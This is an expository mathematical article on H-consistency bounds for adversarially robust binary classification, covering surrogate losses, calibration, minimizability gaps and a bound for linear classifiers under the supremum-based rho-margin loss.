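# H-consistency bounds for adversarial losses over linear models and shallow neural networks

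## Robust error, surrogate losses and restricted classes

H-consistency bounds are inequalities in statistical learning theory that relate a classifier's error on the task itself to its error on the substitute loss that the training algorithm minimises. H is the hypothesis set, the class of functions the algorithm searches, such as all linear functions whose weights stay below some limit. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022) named these inequalities in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers* and proved them for both ordinary classification and adversarial classification, where an attacker may alter each input slightly before it reaches the classifier.

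The adversarial case drew attention after Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that imperceptible changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a traffic sign that a self-driving car might misread because of a small advertising sticker. A popular remedy is adversarial training, which finds the worst version of each training input that an attacker could produce and minimises a well-behaved loss on those versions. A low value of that loss is reassuring only if it guarantees few errors under attack, or at least a number close to the lowest achievable. Whether it does depends on the loss and the data, and possibly on H.

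### Counting errors under attack

A binary classifier here is a function h that gives every input x a real-valued score. A positive score predicts the label +1 and a negative score the label −1. The margin, y·h(x), is positive exactly when the prediction matches the true label y.

Take inputs on the line, the classifier h(x) = 2x − 0.5, and a single point x = 0.3 with label y = +1. The score is 0.1, so the classifier gets the point right. Now let an attacker move the input by up to γ = 0.1, to anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. At x' = 0.2 the score is −0.1 and the prediction is wrong. The robust zero-one loss turns this kind of failure into a definition:

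ℓ_γ(h, x, y) = 1 if y·h(x') ≤ 0 for some x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ γ, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, ℓ_γ equals 1, while the ordinary zero-one loss (the case γ = 0) equals 0. A score of exactly zero counts as an error whichever label is true. The robust risk is the average of ℓ_γ over the data distribution, which is the probability that the model already misclassifies a random example or that the attacker can make it do so.

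Nobody minimises the robust risk directly. The loss is a step function, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues add that the minimisation is NP-hard for most hypothesis sets, which in practice rules out an efficient general algorithm. Training therefore starts from a margin loss Φ, a function of the margin that falls, or at least never rises, as the margin grows. The supremum-based loss is the value of Φ at the attacker's best choice:

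Φ̃(h, x, y) = sup of Φ(y·h(x')) over all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ γ.

Because Φ is non-increasing, the loss is largest where the margin is smallest, so the supremum over x' becomes an infimum over the same x' inside Φ: Φ̃(h, x, y) = Φ(inf y·h(x')). The attacker therefore affects the loss on an example only through the worst-case margin. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) use this identity in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* and credit it to Yin and colleagues.

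### The worst-case margin of a linear classifier

For a linear function h(x) = w·x + b that number has a closed form. Write the altered input as x' = x + δ, where the size of δ in the ℓ_p norm is at most γ. Then

y·h(x + δ) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ),

and only the last term depends on the attacker, who wants it as negative as possible. How negative it can get is a matter of the dual norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) has the standard definition: the dual norm of w is the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ of norm at most 1. For the ℓ_p norm the dual is the ℓ_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Scaling δ up to length γ multiplies the largest value by γ, and the attacker is free to choose the sign, so

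inf y·h(x') = y(w·x + b) − γ‖w‖_q.

In the running example, ‖w‖_q is |2| = 2, so the worst-case margin is 0.1 − 0.1·2 = −0.1, as we found above by trying x' = 0.2. The distance from the point to the decision boundary is the ordinary margin divided by the norm of w, here 0.1/2 = 0.05. The attacker can move the point by up to 0.1, which is far enough to cross the boundary at 0.25.

In higher dimensions, the attacker's effect on the margin depends on the norm that limits the perturbation. With weights w = (3, −4), an attacker who can change every coordinate by up to γ (p = ∞, q = 1) can reduce the margin by up to 7γ. The maximum reduction is 5γ under a Euclidean budget (p = q = 2) and 4γ if the absolute changes to the coordinates can sum to at most γ (p = 1, q = ∞). In each case the maximum reduction is γ‖w‖_q for every x and both labels, so a linear classifier is robustly correct on an example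 exactly when its ordinary margin exceeds γ‖w‖_q.

Neural networks have no such formula in general. A network's slope varies with the input, and Awasthi, Frank and Mohri cite a proof that even checking a model's robustness at a single input can be NP-hard.

### Two classes and four losses

The bounds for binary classification concern two hypothesis sets, which Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral thesis that collects and extends this line of work, defines on the unit ball of the ℓ_p norm, the set of inputs with ‖x‖_p ≤ 1. The linear class contains

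h(x) = w·x + b, with ‖w‖_q ≤ W and |b| ≤ B.

The other class consists of networks with one hidden layer of n units:

h(x) = u_1(w_1·x + b)_+ + … + u_n(w_n·x + b)_+, with ‖u‖_1 ≤ Λ, every ‖w_j‖_q ≤ W, and |b| ≤ B.

Here (z)_+ = max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The output weights u_j may be positive or negative, the sum of their absolute values is at most Λ, and all units share the bias b.

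The constants W, B and Λ limit how large a score can get. A linear function in the class has |h(x)| ≤ W‖x‖_p + B, and a network has |h(x)| ≤ Λ(W‖x‖_p + B). At the centre of the ball, where x = 0, these bounds reduce to B and ΛB. The limits do not affect the robust zero-one loss as long as the score can still take the correct sign. Multiplying the running example by three gives 6x − 1.5, which leaves the boundary at 0.25 and ℓ_γ at 1 for the labelled point. A surrogate loss changes, because the worst-case margin falls from −0.1 to −0.3.

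Four margin losses recur in the theory. The table lists their formulas and their values for the running example, without an attacker (margin 0.1) and with one (worst-case margin −0.1).

| Loss | Φ(t) | Convex | Φ(0.1) | Φ(−0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | yes | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−t)) | yes | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Sigmoid, with k = 1 | 1 − tanh(kt) | no | 0.90 | 1.10 |
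| ρ-margin, with ρ = 1 | min(1, max(0, 1 − t/ρ)) | no | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The hinge, logistic, sigmoid and ρ-margin losses hardly differ near a margin of zero, but they differ further out. At a margin of −3, the hinge loss is 4 and the logistic loss is about 4.4, while the sigmoid loss is just under 2 and the ρ-margin loss is exactly 1. The constant k sets how steeply the sigmoid loss falls, and the ρ-margin loss is zero at margins of ρ or more.

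All four equal 1 at t = 0 and never increase, so none of them lies below the zero-one step. The robust risk of any classifier is therefore at most its supremum-based risk. If training brings the surrogate risk down to 0.02, at most 2 per cent of examples are open to attack. But with noisy labels or a tightly restricted class, the surrogate risk may never get near zero. Suppose the lowest value attainable in H is 0.6 and training reaches 0.61. The classifier is then nearly optimal for the surrogate, but this bound guarantees only that its robust risk is at most 0.61, when some other member of H might have a robust risk of 0.1. A stronger guarantee requires comparing how far each risk exceeds its lowest value in H.

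### Excess risk

For a loss ℓ, write R_ℓ(h) for the risk of h, the expected loss over the data distribution, and R_ℓ(H) for the lowest risk attainable in H (strictly the infimum, since no single member need reach it). Let "all" stand for the set of all measurable functions, which for practical purposes means every function whatever. The excess risk of h over all functions then splits in two:

R_ℓ(h) − R_ℓ(all) = [R_ℓ(h) − R_ℓ(H)] + [R_ℓ(H) − R_ℓ(all)].

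The first bracket is the excess risk in the class, which much of the literature calls the estimation error. More data and better optimisation can shrink it. The second is the approximation error, which results from restricting the search to H, so training on H cannot reduce it. The identity holds for any loss, so a surrogate and the robust zero-one loss each have their own split, and their approximation errors may differ. For example, a linear class may contain a classifier with the lowest possible robust risk but be unable to produce the large scores needed for a lower hinge loss.

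### Risk at a single input, and the minimizability gap

Proofs in this area work at one input at a time. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x carries the label +1. The conditional risk of h at x, written C_ℓ(h, x), is the expected loss over the label alone. To compute it, multiply the loss for the label +1 by η(x) and the loss for the label −1 by 1 − η(x), and add the two.

Averaging the conditional risk C_ℓ(h, x) over x gives the risk of h. The conditional regret is C_ℓ(h, x) − C_ℓ(H, x), where C_ℓ(H, x) is the lowest conditional risk any member of H attains at x.

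Suppose that at x = 0.3 the label is +1 with probability 0.9, and that the attacker can move the input anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. The classifier h(x) = 2x − 0.5 then has conditional robust risk 1, because the attacker can make h negative by moving the input to 0.2 if the label is +1, and h is already wrong at 0.3 if the label is −1. The function 2x + 0.5 is positive on the whole interval and has conditional robust risk 0.1, the minimum, so the regret of h is 0.9. Without the attacker, h predicts the more likely label and has zero regret.

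The lowest risk in H requires one hypothesis to serve all inputs, whereas C_ℓ(H, x) lets a different hypothesis serve each. The difference between the two is the minimizability gap:

M_ℓ(H) = R_ℓ(H) − E_x[C_ℓ(H, x)].

It is never negative. A small example without an attacker shows how it arises. The inputs are −0.5, always labeled +1, and 0.5, always labeled −1, each with probability one half. H is the linear class with W = 1 and B = 0.25, and the loss is the hinge loss.

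At −0.5 the highest score in the class is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, from the function −x + 0.25, and the hinge loss is 0.25. At 0.5 the lowest score is −0.75, from −x − 0.25, and the hinge loss is again 0.25. The average of the best conditional risks is therefore 0.25. But these two functions have opposite biases. A single function wx + b has hinge losses of at least 1 + w/2 − b and 1 + w/2 + b at the two points. The bias cancels in their average, which is at least 1 + w/2. Since w is at least −1, the average is at least 0.5, and the function −x attains this value. The best risk in the class is therefore 0.5, and the gap is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

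Some function outside the class scores +1 and −1 at the two points and has zero hinge risk, so the approximation error is 0.5, twice the gap. The gap in the same class is zero for the ordinary zero-one loss, since −x classifies both points correctly. The gap therefore depends on the loss, the class and the distribution, and training cannot reduce it.

The gap appears in the theory because the excess risk in the class plus the gap equals the average conditional regret, an identity stated in the preliminaries of *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026). In the example, the function −0.5x has margin 0.25 and hinge loss 0.75 at both points. Its excess risk in the class is 0.25 and the gap is also 0.25, so they sum to the average regret, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An inequality between regrets proved for each input therefore becomes, after averaging, an inequality between excess risks plus their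 gaps.

Mohri and Zhong also note that the gap never exceeds the approximation error. This holds for ordinary losses, because a function that can take any value at each input can reach the best conditional risk at every input simultaneously. It fails for the robust zero-one loss ℓ_γ. Zhong points out that the gap of ℓ_γ is in general strictly positive even when H contains all measurable functions, in which case the approximation error is zero by definition. The gap arises because two nearby inputs can share altered versions, and a score that is correct for one input at those shared points may be an error for the other.

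### From one input to every hypothesis

We can use these quantities to define when a surrogate is a good substitute for the robust zero-one loss. Several definitions are in use, and the guarantees they give practitioners differ considerably.

H-calibration concerns a single input. For every tolerance ε > 0, there must be a δ > 0 such that any h in H whose conditional surrogate risk is within δ of the lowest in the class also has conditional robust risk within ε of the lowest. In the uniform version that Awasthi, Frank and colleagues adopt, the same δ must work for all inputs, hypotheses and values of the label probability η. H-calibration is comparatively easy to check because it depends on the data distribution only through η.

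H-consistency describes how risks over a whole distribution behave in the limit. It requires that if a sequence of hypotheses in H drives the excess surrogate risk in the class to zero, the excess robust risk in the class also goes to zero. Calibration is often enough for this in ordinary classification, but Awasthi and colleagues proved that it is not enough under attack. Even where consistency holds, it does not bound the excess robust risk of a particular classifier, because it describes only the limit and training always stops at some positive excess surrogate risk.

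An H-consistency bound supplies the number. In its plainest form it is an inequality

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ f(R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H))

that holds for every h in H, where R_γ is the robust risk, R_Φ̃ the supremum-based risk and f a non-decreasing function. If f is continuous at zero and f(0) = 0, consistency follows at once. The bounds that people actually prove mostly carry the gaps:

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) + M_γ(H) ≤ Γ(R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H) + M_Φ̃(H)),

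with Γ increasing, concave and zero at zero. The shape of Γ makes a practical difference. If the sum in the bracket on the right is 0.01, a linear Γ(t) = t leaves at most 0.01 on the left, and Γ(t) = √t leaves up to 0.1. The surrogate's gap makes a difference too. If it is large, the right-hand side stays large even for a hypothesis that minimises the surrogate perfectly, and the step from the bound to consistency is safe only when that gap is zero or something else offsets it.

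Some bounds hold for every distribution and others need an assumption about label noise. The usual one is Massart's noise condition: for some β between 0 and 1/2, with 0 excluded,

|η(x) − 1/2| ≥ β for almost every x.

With β = 0.3, one of the two labels has probability at least 0.8 at almost every input, and with β = 1/2 the input determines the label. The condition excludes inputs whose label is close to a coin toss. It applies to the unaltered inputs and does not involve γ. Massart and Nédélec (2006) introduced it in *Risk bounds for statistical learning* to find out how fast the error of a learned classifier can fall as the number n of training examples grows. Without the condition, the best achievable rate is of order √(V/n), where V, the VC dimension, measures the richness of the class. With noise-free labels, the rate improves to V/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Zhong uses the condition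 to obtain bounds for the supremum-based hinge and sigmoid surrogate losses, which have no useful bounds for general distributions.

The class-restricted approach of Awasthi and colleagues, used so far, compares the robust risk of h with the lowest robust risk in H, and its surrogate risk with the lowest surrogate risk in H. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) takes the all-functions approach, which compares each risk with its minimum over all Borel measurable functions. In the two-point example, the classifier −x has an excess hinge risk of 0 under the class-restricted approach and 0.5 under the all-functions approach.

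## The case for judging a loss against the best classifier in the class

In ordinary classification, no classifier has a lower error than the Bayes-optimal one, which predicts the most likely label at every input. A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if driving its risk down to the infimum over all measurable functions also drives the error down to the Bayes-optimal level. A learner restricted to H may be unable to approach that infimum. In the two-point example above, every function in the linear class has a hinge risk at least 0.5 above it, so the Bayes-consistency of the hinge loss implies nothing about the classifier that training picks from the class. Those who judge a loss within H conclude that the learned classifier should be compared with the best one in H.

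### A Bayes-consistent loss on an easy problem

Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, showed that the difficulty can arise on very simple data. They studied classification into k classes with no attacker. The learner fits one scoring function h_z for each class z and predicts the class with the highest score. For an input x of class y, they compared two losses:

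L_CS = max(0, 1 − h_y(x) + max over z ≠ y of h_z(x))

L_logit = −h_y(x) + Σ_z log(1 + e^(h_z(x)))

L_CS, which Crammer and Singer introduced in 2001, is zero once the true class leads every other class by at least 1. Unlike L_logit, L_CS is not Bayes-consistent. A single input with three possible classes, of probability 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, is enough to show this. The expected L_CS for this input is lowest when all three scores are equal. Raising the third score slightly barely changes the expected loss, but the classifier then predicts the third class, and its error is 1/7 above the Bayes-optimal level.

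Long and Servedio drew inputs from the unit sphere in 100 dimensions and labelled them with a linear target classifier for ten classes, so a perfect linear classifier existed. They trained linear scoring functions on 10,000 examples with each loss, tested them on 10,000 more, and repeated this for five random targets. Average test accuracy was 94.4 per cent with L_CS and 87.5 per cent with L_logit. On one target, the accuracies were 94.2 and 82.6 per cent.

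They attribute the result to how they built the targets. The ten weight vectors lay in a plane, so several were similar, and a good linear classifier had to give high scores to several classes at once. L_CS adds no penalty for this as long as the true class's score is far enough ahead, but L_logit penalises every high score for a wrong class, however large the lead.

Long and Servedio defined realizable H-consistency to capture the strength of L_CS. A distribution is realizable with respect to H if some scoring functions from H classify it without error. A loss is realizable H-consistent if, for every realizable distribution and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any scoring functions from H whose expected loss is within δ of the lowest in H have an error of at most ε.

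They proved that L_CS has this property for every class closed under scaling, meaning that the class contains every multiple of each of its members. If some scoring functions in the class classify perfectly, the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score is positive with probability 1. So for some κ > 0, the gap is at most κ with probability at most ε/2. Dividing all the scores by κ gives scoring functions that are also in the class. Their loss is zero wherever the original gap exceeded κ, because the new gap exceeds 1, and at most 1 elsewhere, because the true class still scores highest. Their expected loss is therefore at most ε/2, so any scoring functions within ε/2 of the lowest expected loss in the class have an expected loss of at most ε. Since L_CS is at least 1 on every misclassified example, their error is also at most ε.

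Dividing by κ is the step that requires the class to be closed under scaling. The set of all linear functions is closed under scaling, but the linear class with a weight limit W is not, because the rescaled weights may exceed W.

L_logit fails even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Long and Servedio placed eight classes in the plane, one point each, at 45-degree intervals on the unit circle. Alternate points have probability 1/5 each, and the other four have probability 1/20 each. A linear classifier can label all eight correctly. Yet the linear scores that minimise the expected L_logit misclassify all four less likely points, giving an error of at least 1/5, because the weight vectors of the more likely classes are long enough to give those classes higher scores there.

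Later work on H-consistency bounds, such as *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024), cites Long and Servedio's result as evidence that Bayes-consistency does not always improve performance. But the result does not justify L_CS in every setting. Zhong shows that L_CS and similar losses built on a convex function have no non-trivial H-consistency bound in general, and obtains bounds for them only by assuming realizability.

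### Changing the scoring functions instead of the loss

Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, traced the failure to the scoring functions. L_logit is a one-vs-all loss, so it is low when each score is positive on its own class and negative on all the others. With linear scores, this requires a hyperplane for each class that separates it from the rest. But a classifier that picks the highest of several linear scores divides the space into polytopes, whose boundaries have corners. Such a classifier can therefore be perfect even when some classes can't be separated from the rest by a single hyperplane.

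Their remedy keeps the loss and trains it on the scores

f_y(x) = min over z ≠ y of [(w_y − w_z)·x + (b_y − b_z)].

Here f_y is the linear score of class y minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is non-negative exactly where class y has the highest linear score. The number of parameters stays the same, and so does the set of classifiers, because picking the highest f_y gives the same prediction as picking the highest w_y·x + b_y. Zhang and Agarwal proved that minimising L_logit over these scores is consistent whenever a linear classifier can label the data perfectly. In a two-dimensional test with four classes, accuracy rose from 0.886 to 0.986.

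The change makes training non-convex, and training took two to three times as long as with L_CS, which generally did about as well. For that reason, Zhang and Agarwal do not recommend the change in practice. On real data, the new scores raised the accuracy of L_logit from 0.65 to 0.79 on the Sensorless benchmark and lowered it from 0.41 to 0.38 on the CIFAR10 image benchmark.

They also partly explained the success of L_CS. It can fail only if there are inputs at which no class has a probability of one half or more, and in a realizable distribution one class has probability 1 at every input. The usual multinomial logistic loss is both Bayes-consistent and realizable H-consistent for linear classifiers. These results weaken the suggestion that Bayes-consistency is a handicap, but the main point still holds, because the success of L_logit depends on the functions over which the learner minimises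 it, and Bayes-consistency does not depend on those functions.

### Why convex losses fail under attack

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) brought the class-restricted view to robust classification in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. Their class consists of the linear functions h(x) = w·x with ‖w‖₂ = 1 on the Euclidean unit ball. Because the norm is fixed, the robust loss depends only on the margin y·h(x). The loss ℓ_γ is 1 when y·h(x) ≤ γ and 0 otherwise, which is the zero-one loss shifted right by γ.

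For an input x of length greater than γ, let s = h(x). The classifier withstands the attack if s > γ and the label is +1, or if s < −γ and the label is −1. In the band |s| ≤ γ it fails for both labels, because the attacker can make the score zero or give it the wrong sign. When the labels are equally likely (η = 1/2), the conditional robust risk is therefore 1 inside the band and 1/2 outside it. A calibrated surrogate must have a strictly lower conditional risk somewhere outside the band than anywhere inside it.

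At η = 1/2 the conditional surrogate risk is the average of Φ(s) and Φ(−s), which is symmetric about s = 0. If Φ is convex, the average is also convex, so it reaches its minimum at zero, in the middle of the band. For the logistic loss, the average is 1 at s = 0 and about 1.17 at s = ±1. For the hinge loss, it is 1 everywhere from −1 to 1, so a score of zero does as well as any other score in the class. A classifier with s = 0 therefore has zero surrogate regret but a robust regret of 1/2, so no convex Φ is calibrated. The supremum-based version also fails for convex Φ, because for unit-norm linear functions it shifts Φ to the right by γ, and the shifted function is still convex.

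A calibrated loss needs a hill over the band where a convex loss has a bowl. Bao and colleagues looked for one among losses that are bounded, continuous and non-increasing, with Φ(−s) > Φ(s) for γ < s ≤ 1. They also required the conditional risk to be quasiconcave in s for every η, meaning that it never falls and then rises again. Such a loss is calibrated if and only if

Φ(γ) + Φ(−γ) > Φ(s) + Φ(−s) for every s with γ < s ≤ 1.

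The sigmoid loss narrowly fails the inequality, because Φ(s) + Φ(−s) is the same for every s. Shifting the loss to the right by any β > 0 makes it satisfy the inequality. The ρ-margin loss needs no shift when ρ > γ, because Φ(s) + Φ(−s) equals 2 − s/ρ for s between 0 and ρ and therefore decreases across the edge of the band.

This is the corrected form of the theorem. The published paper measured the surrogate regret at x against the lowest conditional risk at any input in the ball, but calibration is defined by the lowest at x itself. Its condition also compared the edge of the band only with s = 1. An input at distance 0.5 from the centre cannot score above 0.5, so a loss could pass the old test even if its curve was flat over all the scores available there. After Awasthi and colleagues raised these problems, Bao and colleagues rewrote the whole paper as a corrigendum. The theorem on convex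 losses did not change. For the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at margin −1 to 0 at margin 1, the range of admissible shifts shrank from 0 < β < 2 to 1 − γ < β < 1 + γ. Bao and colleagues also withdrew the statement that calibration always implies consistency.

Its experiments only partly support the theory. On two synthetic data sets, the excess robust risk tended to zero with the shifted ramp and sigmoid losses and stayed well above zero with the logistic loss, as the theory predicts. But the hinge loss, which is not calibrated either, came close to the optimum on one of the two. On MNIST handwritten digits, with γ = 0.1, the robust error in telling 0 from 1 was 1.7 per cent with the sigmoid loss, 3.4 with the ramp, 8.7 with the hinge and 32.1 with the logistic loss. In telling 0 from 5, the ramp and hinge losses tied at 23.3 per cent and the sigmoid loss came last at 34.0. The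 digit experiments used a shift of β = 0.5, which is outside the corrected range of 0.9 to 1.1 for the ramp loss, so calibration cannot explain why that loss did well.

### Other classes, and a loss that is calibrated

The general test for calibration comes from Ingo Steinwart's 2007 work. For each input x, label probability η and tolerance ε > 0, the test uses the lowest surrogate regret among the hypotheses in H whose robust regret at x is at least ε. The surrogate is calibrated if and only if this number is positive for every x, η and ε.

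Awasthi and colleagues used the test in their 2021 study of calibration to extend the negative result well beyond unit-norm linear functions. Suppose that H contains the zero function and that, for some input x, it also contains one function that is positive on the whole ball of radius γ around x and another that is negative there. Then no supremum-based loss with a convex, non-increasing Φ is calibrated. Calibration again fails at η = 1/2. Let m and M be the lowest and highest values of h on the ball. The conditional surrogate risk is the average of Φ(m) and Φ(−M), which by convexity is at least Φ((m − M)/2). This is at least Φ(0) because m ≤ M and Φ is non-increasing. The zero function attains this minimum even though it is wrong for both labels.

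Multi-layer networks and the set of all measurable functions meet these requirements. So do the bounded linear and one-hidden-layer classes defined earlier, provided B > 0. By a separate theorem, the same result holds for unit-norm linear functions and for generalized linear models, which have the form g(w·x) + b with ‖w‖ = 1, g non-decreasing and |b| at most some limit G.

*A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) weakens the definition of calibration by letting δ depend on the input and on η. An earlier version of the calibration study used a single δ for all inputs and all values of η, and its positive theorems required G or the network's output limit Λ to be unbounded. The weaker definition removes that restriction, and the conference version of the study adopts it.

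One example is the class of functions (w·x)_+ + b, with ‖w‖ = 1, |b| ≤ G and G > 1 + γ. The ρ-margin loss, evaluated at the unaltered input, is calibrated for this class exactly when γ < ρ ≤ G. The lower limit makes Φ(s) + Φ(−s) larger inside the band |s| ≤ γ than outside it. The upper limit is needed because scores can reach G + ‖x‖ on the positive side but only −G on the negative side. If the loss were still falling beyond G, a positive score could have the lower surrogate risk even when the label +1 was slightly less likely. For unit-norm linear functions, Awasthi and colleagues give the threshold as ρ > 1, which is stricter than their own criterion. For instance, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 meet the criterion, because Φ(s) + Φ(−s) is 1.8 at the edge of the band and lower everywhere beyond it.

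The supremum-based ρ-margin loss does better still, because it is calibrated for every symmetric class, meaning every class that contains −h whenever it contains h. Examples are the classes of linear functions, one-hidden-layer networks and all measurable functions. The loss is calibrated for these classes because it is capped at 1. If h takes both signs, or the value zero, within the attacker's reach, the worst-case margin is at most zero for both labels and the conditional surrogate risk is 1, its maximum. A function that robustly predicts the more likely label has a lower risk. If h robustly predicts the less likely label, −h has a lower surrogate risk than h.

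### Calibrated losses that are not consistent

Calibration is a condition on each input separately, but training produces one hypothesis for all inputs. Awasthi and colleagues showed that the calibrated losses of Bao and colleagues are not consistent, and that no continuous surrogate is consistent for the adversarial loss without assumptions on the distribution.

An example with two points in the plane shows what goes wrong. The points (1, 0) and (0, 0.2) each have probability 1/2 and label +1, and γ = 0.1. H is the class of unit-norm linear functions, and the surrogate is the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 2, which is calibrated by either threshold. If w makes an angle θ with the first axis, the two margins are cos θ and 0.2 sin θ. At θ = 60° they are 0.50 and 0.17. Both exceed γ, so this classifier's robust risk is zero.

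For θ between 0° and 90°, the surrogate risk is 1 − (cos θ + 0.2 sin θ)/4. Its minimum, 0.745, is at about 11°, where the margin of the second point is only 0.04. The attacker can flip the prediction on that point, so the exact minimiser of a calibrated surrogate has a robust risk of 1/2. The robust classifier at 60° has a higher surrogate risk, 0.832. The supremum-based version of the same loss also fails here, because its minimum is at θ = 0°.

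The best angle is 0° for the first point alone and 90° for the second alone, and no single w is close to optimal for both. If each point could have its own hypothesis, the average surrogate risk would be 0.700, so the surrogate's minimizability gap is 0.045. Steinwart proved that calibration implies consistency when the gaps of both losses are zero, but the gaps are generally nonzero under attack.

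Awasthi and colleagues therefore looked for other conditions and found two that are sufficient together: the lowest robust risk in H is zero, and some member of H attains the lowest surrogate risk of any measurable function. Under these conditions, the ρ-margin loss is consistent for linear and generalized linear classes for which it is calibrated, and its supremum-based version is consistent for every symmetric class. The two-point example meets the first condition but not the second. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 2 is zero only at margins of 2 or more, and no unit-norm function on the unit ball has a score above 1, so no member of H can reach the surrogate risk of zero that an unrestricted function could.

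These assumptions are strong. A robust risk of zero rules out label noise, and without noise unrestricted functions can push the ρ-margin risk to zero, so some member of H must also reach exactly zero. For the supremum-based version, the conclusion then follows without calibration theory, because the surrogate risk is an upper bound on the robust risk and training can drive it to zero. The assumptions are probably far from necessary, though. Bao and colleagues point out that their calibrated losses approached the optimum on both synthetic data sets, neither of which satisfies the assumptions.

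### From a limit to a number

Realizable H-consistency and the consistency theorems of Awasthi and colleagues cover only distributions that H can classify without error, and they describe only a limit. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) contrasts this with H-consistency bounds, which hold for every distribution and without taking a limit. The paper adds that in ordinary multiclass classification such bounds imply realizable H-consistency, because the minimizability gaps vanish when H can classify perfectly. This last step requires that the functions in H can be scaled up enough. In the earlier two-point example with W = 1, the hinge loss had a minimizability gap of 0.25 even though −x classified both points correctly.

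Consistency does not bound the robust regret of a classifier that only approximately minimises the surrogate. Non-uniform calibration doesn't either, because its δ depends on the input and can be arbitrarily close to zero. Bao and colleagues, again citing Steinwart, note that a useful bound for every distribution requires uniform calibration. Proving a bound therefore means finding the smallest surrogate regret, over all inputs, that a given robust regret allows.

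## Deriving the bound for linear classifiers

For the linear class with bias limit B, Awasthi and colleagues proved in 2022 that every h in the class satisfies

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) + M_γ(H) ≤ (ρ / min(B, ρ)) · [R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H) + M_Φ̃(H)],

where Φ̃ is the supremum-based ρ-margin loss. The inequality holds for every distribution on the unit ball, however noisy the labels. With B = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the factor on the right is 2. The proof combines a general theorem, which works for any class and any pair of losses, with a calculation for linear functions.

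### From regrets to risks

Write ΔC_γ(h, x) for the conditional robust regret of h at x and ΔC_Φ̃(h, x) for its conditional surrogate regret. Suppose we have a convex function Ψ with Ψ(0) = 0 such that, for every h in H and every input x,

Ψ(ΔC_γ(h, x)) ≤ ΔC_Φ̃(h, x).

So whenever h has a certain robust regret at x, its surrogate regret there is at least Ψ of that amount. The theorem states that the same relation then holds between the risks. Its proof, which Zhong gives in full, takes four lines:

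Ψ(R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) + M_γ(H))

= Ψ(E_x[ΔC_γ(h, x)]), because excess risk plus gap is the average regret,

≤ E_x[Ψ(ΔC_γ(h, x))], by Jensen's inequality,

≤ E_x[ΔC_Φ̃(h, x)], by the assumption at each x,

= R_Φ̃(h) − R_Φ̃(H) + M_Φ̃(H), because excess risk plus gap is again the average regret.

By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. For example, if Ψ(r) = r² and h has robust regrets 0 and 0.8 at two equally likely inputs, the average regret is 0.4 and Ψ(0.4) = 0.16, while the average of Ψ is 0.32. If Ψ is not convex, as with √r, the inequality can reverse, and a relation that holds at every input could fail for the averages.

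The gaps come from the first and last lines, because the assumption compares h at each x with the best hypothesis for that x, which may differ between inputs. If one hypothesis were best at every input for both losses, both gaps would be zero and the theorem would relate the excess risks directly.

The gap M_γ(H) on the left is never negative, so dropping it only weakens the inequality, but the surrogate's gap on the right has to stay.

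Zhong also states the theorem with a concave function Γ, bounding the robust regret from above by Γ of the surrogate regret. When Ψ is invertible and increasing, Γ is its inverse and the two forms agree. A further refinement, which the linear case does not need, allows robust regrets of at most some ε to be ignored in the proof but adds a term to the bound.

If H is the set of all measurable functions and there is no attacker, the gaps vanish for ordinary margin losses, and the theorem reduces to the bounds that Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe published in 2006.

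For a single known distribution, the assumption only has to hold at that distribution's inputs, with their actual label probabilities. But a learner seldom knows the distribution, and a bound that covers all distributions needs a Ψ that works for every input x and every value of η(x) between 0 and 1.

### The robust regret at one input

For the robust zero-one loss, the regret at an input x depends only on the signs h takes on the ball of radius γ around x. Let t = max(η(x), 1 − η(x)) be the probability of the more likely label. Zhong computes the regret for symmetric classes, such as the linear class.

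If h has the sign of the more likely label on the whole ball, it fails only on examples with the less likely label, and its conditional robust risk is 1 − t. No hypothesis has a lower risk, so the regret is 0.

If h has the opposite sign on the whole ball, its conditional risk is t and its regret is t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1 = |2η(x) − 1|.

If h takes both signs on the ball, or is zero somewhere in it, the attacker can cause an error for either label, so the conditional risk is 1. The regret is then 1 − (1 − t) = t = |η(x) − 1/2| + 1/2.

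In the earlier example at x = 0.3, with γ = 0.1 and η = 0.9, the robustly right function 2x + 0.5 has zero regret and the sign-changing function 2x − 0.5 has regret 0.9. The function −2x − 0.5 is negative on the whole ball, so it is robustly wrong and has regret 0.8. Under attack, 2x − 0.5 does worse than −2x − 0.5, which still classifies examples with the unlikely label correctly.

These regrets apply when some hypothesis in H has constant sign on the ball. Otherwise, every hypothesis has conditional risk 1 and regret 0.

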